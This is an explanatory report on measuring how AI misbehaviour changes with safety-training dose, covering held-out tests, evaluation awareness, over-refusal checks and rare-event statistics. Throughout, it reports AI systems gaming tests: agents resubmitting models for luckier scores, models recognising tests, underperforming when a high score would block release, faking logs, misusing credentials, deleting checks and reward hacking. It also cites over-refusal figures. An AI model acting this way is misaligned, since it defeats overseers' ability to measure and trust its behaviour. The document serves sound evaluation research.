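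For each failure, the agents optimised a score based on three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline), and combined the shares with a geometric mean. A method therefore scored zero overall if it made no improvement on just one of the tests.

Each failure had a further test whose data was stored under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. It differed from the other tests in scenario (unseen games), domain (a different dataset) or format (tool use instead of text alone). The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten failures.

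Chen and colleagues then used the held-out test to choose among the leading methods, which, as they point out, turned it into a validation set. Their final test was Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents new scenarios and holds a conversation of several turns with the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. They did not use Petri scores to select anything in the main experiment, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

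They also applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. This different kind of held-out check tests whether a training recipe works on a model it wasn't tuned for. A developer who measures a dose-response curve on a small model and plans to use it to make decisions about a large one needs the same check.

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens without these safeguards. When a team of agents optimised for a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes), its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. They repeated this with three teams that each optimised for a different jailbreak test. Every team improved its score on its own test, but the average change on the tests it hadn't seen was close to zero.

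Even with several tests, a higher score did not always mean a better audit. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. On deception, the untrained model had an audit score of 7.5 (lower is safer), the bottom-ranked method 8.1, a middle-ranked one 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with nearly all of the improvement in the lower half of the ranking. As they say, four methods per failure are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow progress, but the audits are a good reason not to treat the score that guided the search as the result.

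The developer should therefore divide the tests into a development set, used for choosing methods, mixing environments and finding bugs, and a sealed final set that covers every rung of the ladder. Someone outside the training team should hold the final set, choose its scenarios, graders and main outcome measures before training starts, and score the models from all the doses together at the end. That person must not give out scores on request. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 attempts at cheating by their agents, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Once the results are known, the final set becomes part of the development set, and the next experiment needs a new final set. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent optimise Petri scores directly, so Petri could not serve as the untouched test.

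### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort even a well-sealed test. If a model recognises a share *a* of the test scenarios, its measured misbehaviour rate is

*a* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't. If a larger dose of training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80%, measured misbehaviour falls from 8.4% to 3.6%, with no change in how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. Recognition that increases with the dose can therefore create a trend even when this behaviour stays the same. If recognition were constant across doses, it would distort the measured rates but not the direction of the trend.

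There is some evidence that models' awareness of being tested grows during training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning model o3, before it had any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Because this rise came from capability training, a compute-matched baseline should show a similar one, and comparing the safety-trained model with that baseline would remove much of the error. Awareness that comes from the safety training itself is harder to correct for. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that some alignment training at least doubled awareness. Neither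 result shows how awareness changes with the number of safety environments, so we can't assume that each additional environment raises it by the same amount.

Awareness of being tested also doesn't always make models behave better. In the o3 training run, misbehaviour stayed high or increased on many of the tests while the model reasoned increasingly about how the tests worked. One reason is that a model can misjudge a test it recognises. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model might correctly conclude that it is in an alignment test but wrongly decide that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

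This fits OpenAI's finding, mentioned earlier, that models with high rates of metagaming (reasoning about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored) respect warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the models think the test is for. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking them. If this holds across doses, a test may correctly show which dose is better but get the size of the improvement wrong.

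Models can recognise a test without saying so, which means a developer cannot reliably correct for awareness by counting how often it appears in their written reasoning. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of o3's capability training and its release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing down its metagaming. In another test, where a high score would stop the model's release, both metagaming and deliberate underperformance increased.

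A flat curve can also hide a change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late model from one line of reinforcement learning. The late model showed more metagaming, but the readable signs of reward-seeking were mostly no higher. The paper's preferred explanation is that reward-seeking had increased but metagaming had corrupted the measurements.

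The developer should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested at every dose of safety training, and report this rate next to the misbehaviour rate. The measured rate should be treated as a minimum, since the model may recognise a test without showing it. A stable rate doesn't prove that the curve of misbehaviour against dose is sound, but a steep rise is a clear warning. The developer can also vary the apparent purpose of a scenario while keeping the temptation the same, which shows how much the model's guess about the test affects its behaviour.

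### Real conversations and adversarial audits

Making tests more realistic addresses the problem more directly, and the most realistic material is what users have already written. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. Using GPT-5.2, they compared these replays with real use and with ordinary tests.

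| Material | Share a detector took for a test | Share with metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 62% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76% |

The replays also predicted changes in behaviour better than OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts. Among 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7, little better than chance. The replays' predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but one was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated setting did not match the real one.

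For a dose-response study, the developer can replay the same conversations with the model from every dose. Differences between users then cancel out, and flaws in the simulation may partly cancel too. The method has limits:

- Each replay covers only one reply, so it misses how users respond to a model that behaves differently.
- Agents need simulated tools. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. With access to the original code and records of earlier responses, the results were realistic enough that another model could hardly tell them from real ones.
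- Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Replays of ordinary conversations also contain few serious temptations, so they cannot replace honeypots. Observing models in live use covers a wider range of tasks than fixed tests do, but users and tasks differ between models, and monitoring can miss misbehaviour. OpenAI uses both methods alongside auditing agents, which alter tasks and environments to search for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

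Auditing agents adapt to the model they are testing, which helps them find failures but makes it harder to compare doses of safety training. If the auditor searches longer on one model, it will probably find more failures. The same auditor should therefore test the model at every dose, with the same instructions and search budget, and without reusing tricks that worked on another model. The result is a failure rate for a stated amount of searching, which is different from the rate in ordinary use.

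### Companion tests

A model can lower its misbehaviour rate by refusing more or by becoming less capable, so every rung of the ladder needs tests for both. On one test in the jailbreak experiments by Chen and colleagues, methods that passed the over-refusal check achieved 43.1% of the possible improvement, while those that failed it achieved 95.2%. Without the check, the methods that failed it would have looked like the best safety methods in the experiment, even though in the worst cases the models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

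The held-out tests should include harmless requests that resemble the safety scenarios as well as ones that resemble everyday use. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that after safety training, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on their alignment tests, where some of the additional refusals may have been appropriate. When they compared scores only on requests that neither model had refused, most of the improvement remained, but it was close to zero on the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning. This comparison is imperfect because the safety-trained model's refusals affect which requests are included. It is still worth reporting for every dose of safety training, because a fall in misbehaviour that appears only when refusals count as good behaviour calls for a different decision from one that appears either way.

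Capability tests should include the skills needed to misbehave. A model that can no longer edit files can't tamper with the tests in a coding task, so its misbehaviour rate will fall even if it is no less inclined to misbehave. The developer also has to decide in advance how large a loss of capability is acceptable, and make the tests large enough to detect it. Chen and colleagues rejected any method whose 95% confidence interval on a capability test lay entirely below that of the untrained model. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score could fall by roughly 11 to 13 points and the method would still pass. All ten of their chosen methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

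## How many trials and training runs does a rare behaviour need?

In December the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

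A trial is one attempt by a model at one scenario. If more safety training halved a cheating rate of 62.8%, about 36 trials per model would usually be enough to show it. At a rate of 0.8%, 36 trials contain no cheating about three times in four, so a developer who saw none after adding safety environments would have learned almost nothing about whether they helped.

### The error in a measured rate

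A trial scores 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. If the true misbehaviour rate is *p*, a single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent scores divides that variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

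The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each of several models 475 times on tests of hacking skill and counted how often they broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, which have standard errors of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 points. The squared standard errors add when comparing two models, so the 5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude has a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 9.1 points. That gap is probably real if the runs were independent. The interval for the gap between the two GPT models runs from −1.5 to 6.9 points, so we can't tell from these trials which of them cheats more.

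When misbehaviour is rare, the precision of its estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many incidents the developer has seen. With *k* incidents, the standard error is roughly the rate divided by √*k*. That is 50% of the rate for 4 incidents and 10% for 100. At a rate of 0.8%, collecting 100 incidents takes about 12,500 trials.

The interval of 1.96 standard errors is also unreliable for small counts. One incident in 200 trials gives a rate of 0.5% and a negative lower limit, which is impossible for a rate. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0 and 100%, runs from about 0.1% to 2.8% in this case.

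When there are no incidents, the estimated standard error is zero, which is wrong. A better approach is to find the true rate *p* at which *n* independent trials would have a 5% chance of producing no incidents. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no incidents in 300 independent trials, the upper 95% limit is therefore about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit this "rule of three" to Hanley and advise surgeons to remember it whenever a report lists no complications.

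Finding no misbehaviour at the largest dose of safety training can easily seem like stronger evidence than it is. If the baseline model misbehaves in 0.5% of trials and the extra training changed nothing, there is still about a 22% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 trials.

### Trials needed to detect a reduction

Before running the test, the developer can calculate how many trials would reliably reveal a reduction of a given size. For a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of trials per model is

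*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its statistical power). Miller derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the two models are tested on unrelated scenarios, with each scenario run once.

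| Rate before | Rate after | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.75% | 21,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Detecting each halving in the table requires enough trials for the worse model to produce between 43 and 47 incidents, so a starting rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials. When the rate falls to around 0.1%, plain counting becomes impractical for most tests, and developers turn to methods such as importance sampling and forecasting.

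Smaller reductions also take many trials to detect, which is a problem for dose-response studies because the later steps of a curve are usually small. In the invented example of 0, 10, 40 and 160 environments, the measured rate was 4% at both 40 and 160. If the true rate had fallen from 4% to 3%, a test with 200 trials per model would have detected the drop only about 8% of the time.

Studies conventionally aim for 80% power, which means missing one real effect in five. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that someone worried about passing an unsafe model should choose a higher figure. Power of 90% takes about a third more trials than 80%, and 95% takes two thirds more than 80%.

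### Why 5,000 trials can be worth 460

All these figures assume independent trials, but developers usually run the same scenario many times. Suppose the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra is the average across all 25 scenarios, weighted equally. The model might cheat 0.8% of the time in each scenario, or 20% of the time in one and never in the other 24. In the second case, more runs would give a more precise estimate of the 20%, but the developer would still have found only one scenario in which the model cheats. A new set of 25 scenarios might contain none like it, or it might contain three.

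Statisticians measure this with the within-scenario correlation *ρ*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if the model misbehaves at the same rate everywhere and 1 if it always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in others. In the example with one bad scenario out of 25, it is about 0.19. With *m* samples (repeated trials) of each scenario, the variance of the average is larger than for independent trials by a factor known as the design effect:

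1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For 100 scenarios with 50 samples each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 5,000 trials are therefore equivalent to 5,000 / 10.8, or about 460, independent trials.

| Scenarios | Samples of each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 360 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 460 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 500 |
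| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,790 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,780 |

If the correlation *ρ* between trials of the same scenario is 0.2, 100 scenarios give an effective sample size of at most 500 (100/*ρ*), however many trials are run. Spreading 5,000 trials over 1,000 scenarios instead of 100 makes the effective sample size about six times larger.

New scenarios cost more than new samples, though, because someone has to write and check them. If a scenario costs as much as *c* samples, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to take about √(*c*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*) samples per scenario. For a correlation of *ρ* = 0.2 and *c* = 100, that is 20. Extra money is better spent on new scenarios if a developer already takes more samples than this, and on more samples if they take far fewer. If *ρ* is close to zero, extra samples are nearly as good as extra scenarios. The developer can estimate *ρ* from a pilot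 test with several samples per scenario, but the estimate will be very rough if the pilot produces only a handful of incidents.

Clustering matters just as much in ordinary capability tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, with and without allowing for shared passages. Allowing for them tripled the standard error, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

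A scenario may not be the right independent unit either. Kaplan's test includes six paraphrases of each question, and the question, not the paraphrase, is treated as the independent unit. If a language model wrote 1,000 scenarios from 40 outlines, it is safer to use the outline as the unit.

### Testing every model on the same scenarios

Some of the error from the choice of scenarios cancels if every model faces the same ones. A scenario that makes the baseline model more likely to misbehave will probably do the same to the safety-trained model, so the developer can calculate the difference between the two models' scores in each scenario and average the differences. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" and shows that it grows with the correlation between the scores.

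For rare behaviour, the gain from testing both models on the same scenarios depends on repeated sampling. Suppose a developer samples each model 50 times on each of 100 scenarios, the within-scenario correlation is 0.2, and a larger dose of safety training halves the misbehaviour rate in every scenario, from 1% to 0.5% on average. If each model had its own 100 scenarios, the standard error of the difference would be 0.52 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. With shared scenarios it would be 0.27 points. That is still too large, because 80% power requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.76 points here. To reach that power, the developer would need about 230 shared scenarios, or about 850 for each model if they were separate.

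With only one sample per scenario, pairing reduces the number of trials needed by only 13% in this example, because two models that each misbehave about 1% of the time rarely do so in the same scenario. Sampling each scenario repeatedly shows which ones elicit misbehaviour more often, and pairing then removes much of the variation between scenarios.

Kaplan used a paired test to check whether two small models became more self-interested after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, without reinforcement learning. With thirty questions in six paraphrases each, the smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it between 63% and 85% of the time. With a set of 35 harmful requests, without paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points, which is too coarse for nearly all the reductions discussed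 here.

### When the judge makes more errors than the model

The judge that decides which trials count as misbehaviour is usually a language model, and even a small error rate matters when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 10,000 trials (0.5%), and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 145 trials, 45 correctly and 100 by mistake. If a larger dose of safety training halves the true rate, the judge will flag about 122. The measured reduction will be 15% instead of 50%, and detecting it will take about 42,000 trials per model, compared with 9,400 for a perfect judge.

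*The First Positive* (2022) gives a medical example, a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, everyone who tests positive has the condition. A false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000 cuts that share to 4.9%. Missed cases lower the share much less. If the test also misses one case in ten, the share drops only to 4.5%.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

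true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this correction turns a flagged rate of 1.445% back into 0.5%. But the developer has to estimate the false-positive rate from transcripts that people have checked. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 innocent transcripts, its actual false-positive rate could be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The corrected misbehaviour rate could then be as high as 1%, or come out below zero.

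It is usually better to have people read every flagged transcript. Reading 145 is manageable and removes the false alarms directly. It doesn't find the cases the judge missed, and a spot check of the other 9,855 transcripts won't help much. If people read 300 of those and find nothing, the rule of three still allows a rate of 1%, or about 99 missed cases, more than twice the 45 that the judge caught. But if the judge misses the same share at every dose, comparisons between doses will still be correct.

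Kaplan's judge had the opposite weakness to the judge in the example. On 200 medical questions with known good and bad answers, it labelled every good answer safe but detected only 77% of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A rate that high didn't matter in Kaplan's experiment, where up to 54% of the answers were harmful, but it would make the judge useless for measuring a rate of 0.5%.

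A different type of detector can catch some of the missed cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used a language-model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files to detect reward hacking in programming tasks, and compared all three with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Asking the model itself is less promising, because AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

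### One test for the whole curve

Four doses give six pairs to compare. The invented results below come from 2,000 independent trials per model.

| Safety environments | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 32 | 1.6% |
| 40 | 26 | 1.3% |
| 160 | 20 | 1.0% |

No step from one dose to the next is statistically significant. The first and last models differ with a p-value of 0.009 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal). With six comparisons, the usual threshold of 0.05 would normally be divided by six, giving about 0.008, so this result narrowly misses the corrected threshold.

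A trend test uses all four models to ask a single question, whether the rate tends to fall as the dose rises. Numbering the doses 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives a p-value of 0.006, with no need to correct for six comparisons. Logistic regression does almost the same thing but also estimates the slope. It fits

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × dose step

and in this example each step multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 0.8. The developer can't simply use the logarithm of the dose, because zero has none, so the numbering of the steps is a choice to make before seeing the results.

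The trend test can miss a change that later reverses. If misbehaviour fell from 2% to 1% and then rose back to 2%, the fitted slope could be zero. Adding a squared term allows the curve to bend but requires more incidents. A common rule of thumb is to have ten incidents per term in the regression. The factorial experiment described earlier varies the number of environments, their variety and the total training. Its regression has three main terms and three for the interactions between pairs, so it would need at least 60 incidents across its eight models.

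Using a suite of held-out tests brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. Kaplan compared each of 40 model versions with itself by having it answer three sets of questions twice. Three of the 120 confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. A developer making 120 real comparisons should expect a few false effects like these even if the safety training did nothing.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 2 × 0.05/*m* and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. They find the last p-value at or below its threshold and accept that result and all those before it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Without correction, six would pass at 0.05. The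 procedure accepts four, because 0.018 is below its threshold of 0.020 and all the later p-values are above theirs. Dividing 0.05 by ten and using that threshold for every test would leave only two.

The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, as tests of the same models plausibly do. A developer who named one main test in advance can judge that test at the 0.05 level and apply the procedure to the rest. Existing statistics are enough for all of this. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, uses only methods that are decades old.

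### How much training runs differ

The trend test above uses 8,000 trials but only four models, like thousands of blood-pressure readings from four patients. Its p-value shows that these four models differ. Repeating the training at the same doses would produce models with somewhat different true rates, because the order of the tasks and the model's attempts during training vary by chance.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated their reinforcement learning four or five times per condition to study how reward hacking spreads into other misconduct. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to cheat on coding problems with faulty tests. Before this training, they gave some of the models documents presenting such cheating as acceptable. Afterwards, they gave every model a misalignment score averaged over ten measures.

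The five runs without the documents had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. A researcher who did only one run of each kind could have found 0.36 without the documents and 0.37 with them, and concluded that the documents made no difference, or found 0.25 and 0.55, and concluded that they more than doubled misalignment.

Because the two ranges don't overlap, a permutation test can show that the difference is unlikely to be chance. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and each would be equally likely if the documents had no effect. The observed division is the most extreme, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible for nine runs divided this way. Jose and Stastny also warn that the error bars in their main chart, which pool the test results from all the runs, can understate the variation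 between runs.

The same arithmetic limits any comparison of two doses. With three runs of each dose, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two equal groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With four runs of each, it is 0.03. A test that assumes the scores follow a bell curve can reach lower p-values with fewer runs, but three runs are too few to check that assumption.

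A much larger collection of runs suggests that even five runs per recipe may not be enough. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen3 models 325 times on coding tasks with exploitable scoring, using 33 different recipes. They recorded the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were reward hacks. Eight recipes had ten runs each, which they repeatedly split into two groups of five. One group's median differed from the other's by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. Ranking the eight recipes by the median of five runs gave a correlation of only 0.67 with the ranking from the other five.

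This was capability training, and Deng and colleagues measured when hacking took over, not how often the finished model misbehaved on held-out tests. That timing may be unusually variable, since a few chance hacks early on can lead to many more. Held-out misbehaviour after safety training could vary less. The results of supervised fine-tuning seem to, at least in Kaplan's study, where two models trained on entirely harmful advice from different random starts became less aligned by 12.1 and 12.4 points. But in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own attempts, so early chance differences have more opportunity to grow, and it would be unwise to assume that runs will give similar results.

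### Dividing the budget between runs and trials

If runs of the same recipe have true rates that vary with a standard deviation of *s*, and the developer tests each of *R* runs on *n* independent trials, the average rate for that dose has a standard error of

√((*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *R*)

Adding trials per run shrinks only the second term inside the brackets, whereas adding runs reduces the contribution of both terms. Suppose the true rate averages 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs. One run with 10,000 trials gives a standard error of 1.02 points, while four runs with 250 trials each give 0.80. The four runs give a more precise estimate with a tenth as many trials in total, but they cost four times as much to train.

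If measured rates vary by 1 point from run to run, a developer needs five or six runs at each dose to detect a 2-point difference between two doses, and about 17 to detect a 1-point difference. Few developers can afford that many runs with large models, so most published curves will continue to have one run per dose.

A single run per dose is enough for some purposes. A developer choosing which of two finished models to release only needs to compare those two models, so variation between runs is irrelevant. That variation matters when the developer wants to know whether another 120 environments would help the next model.

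One run per dose can also support a claim about the overall trend if there are enough doses. If the dose had no effect, the misbehaviour rates of four models trained at different doses would still rise or fall steadily with dose 2 times in 24, for a p-value of 0.08. With five models this would happen 2 times in 120, or 0.017. A developer who can afford five runs and wants to know the general direction therefore learns more from five different doses than from repeating one of them. With two runs at each of four doses, results that fall in order of dose with no overlap between doses have a p-value below 0.001.

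A single run can't support a claim about one point on the curve. If misbehaviour is lowest at 40 environments and higher at 160, the result at 40 may be low by chance. The developer should repeat the doses that the decision depends on before acting on such a dip. If that is too expensive, they can repeat one dose several times on a smaller model and use the spread as a provisional estimate for the large one, as long as they disclose where the estimate came from.

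## How can failures too rare to count be compared?

Suppose a developer tests two models, one trained on 40 safety environments and one on 160, and finds no failures in 10,000 replies from either. By the rule of three, each could still fail as often as 3 times in 10,000. If the first really fails once in 10,000 replies and the second once in a million, both would get through this test without a failure about 36% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, the first model would fail 250,000 times a day and the second 2,500 times.

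Seeing just ten failures from the second model would take about ten million replies. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate a failure rate without sampling until failures appear. All of these methods can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and when comparing doses of safety training, the size of the error may depend on the dose.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

A model normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so one prompt can lead to many different responses. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million always triggers the failure, in which case the developer has to search through prompts. It could also mean that every prompt triggers the failure once in a million tries, in which case the developer has to search through responses to the same prompt.

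Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced low-probability estimation for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied small models that always chose the most likely next token, and asked how often a random prompt would make a model output a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to measure true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then tested whether methods using only about 65,000 runs could estimate those rates.

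In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 313 harmful requests. An ordinary test, which takes only each model's most likely response, would have shown no difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, because both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. But over 10,000 random responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

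Real failures usually combine both kinds of rarity. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million tries. They had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and for one of the new wordings the estimated rate of harmful answers was 19%. A very low rate on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low on similar prompts.

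### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set. Their method uses this growth to forecast failures that the test was too small to show:

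1. Take a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least *ψ*: log(share) = *aψ* + *b*.
4. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in *n* reaches is *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*, which converts back to a probability through *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

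The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that, for many distributions, the highest values in large samples approximately follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, whose tail is straight on this scale, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by a constant factor.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

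| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The last row extends the measurements by three orders of magnitude, which is as far as Jones and colleagues tested the method. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000, all asking for dangerous chemical or biological instructions. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been off by far more than the average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because they understate the risk.

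With errors of that size, two separate forecasts could differ a hundredfold even when the models are equally safe. The developer should at least use the same prompts for every dose, so that a lucky or unlucky draw affects all the models. The developer should also forecast many behaviours rather than one. The prompts have to resemble those in real use, because the method corrects for a difference in the number of prompts but not in the kind.

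The total risk depends on all the prompts, not just the worst one. If *n* prompts with elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ each get one response, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure give a 63% chance of at least one.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasting needs an elicitation probability for each prompt, and direct sampling is an expensive way to get one. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing responses from a different model, the proposal, which fails much more often. The developer then weights each failure by how much less likely it is under the model being tested:

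estimated rate = (1/*k*) × the sum, over *k* responses, of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge counts response *x* as a failure and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of *x* under the tested model and the proposal.

Suppose a model hides a failed experiment by faking a log entry in 80 responses per million and by deleting the entry in 20 per million, so its failure rate is 100 per million. A proposal fakes the entry in 40% of its responses and deletes it in 10%. Dividing the model's rate by the proposal's gives both kinds of failure a weight of 0.0002 (0.00008/0.4 and 0.00002/0.1). Among 500 responses from the proposal, about 250 are failures, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which equals the model's failure rate. The standard error is about 4.5% of that rate. Direct sampling would need around five million responses for the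 same precision.

The reduction in samples is much smaller in practice, because a response has many tokens and its weight is the product of the ratios at all of them. Small differences between the two models multiply, so a few responses can account for most of the total weight. Angell and colleagues matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. They built the proposal by steering the model. They averaged its activations (its internal numerical state) over unsafe examples, subtracted the average over safe ones, and added the difference back while the model wrote. Stronger steering produces more failures but also makes the proposal differ more from the tested model, so they searched for the setting that made the weights vary least.

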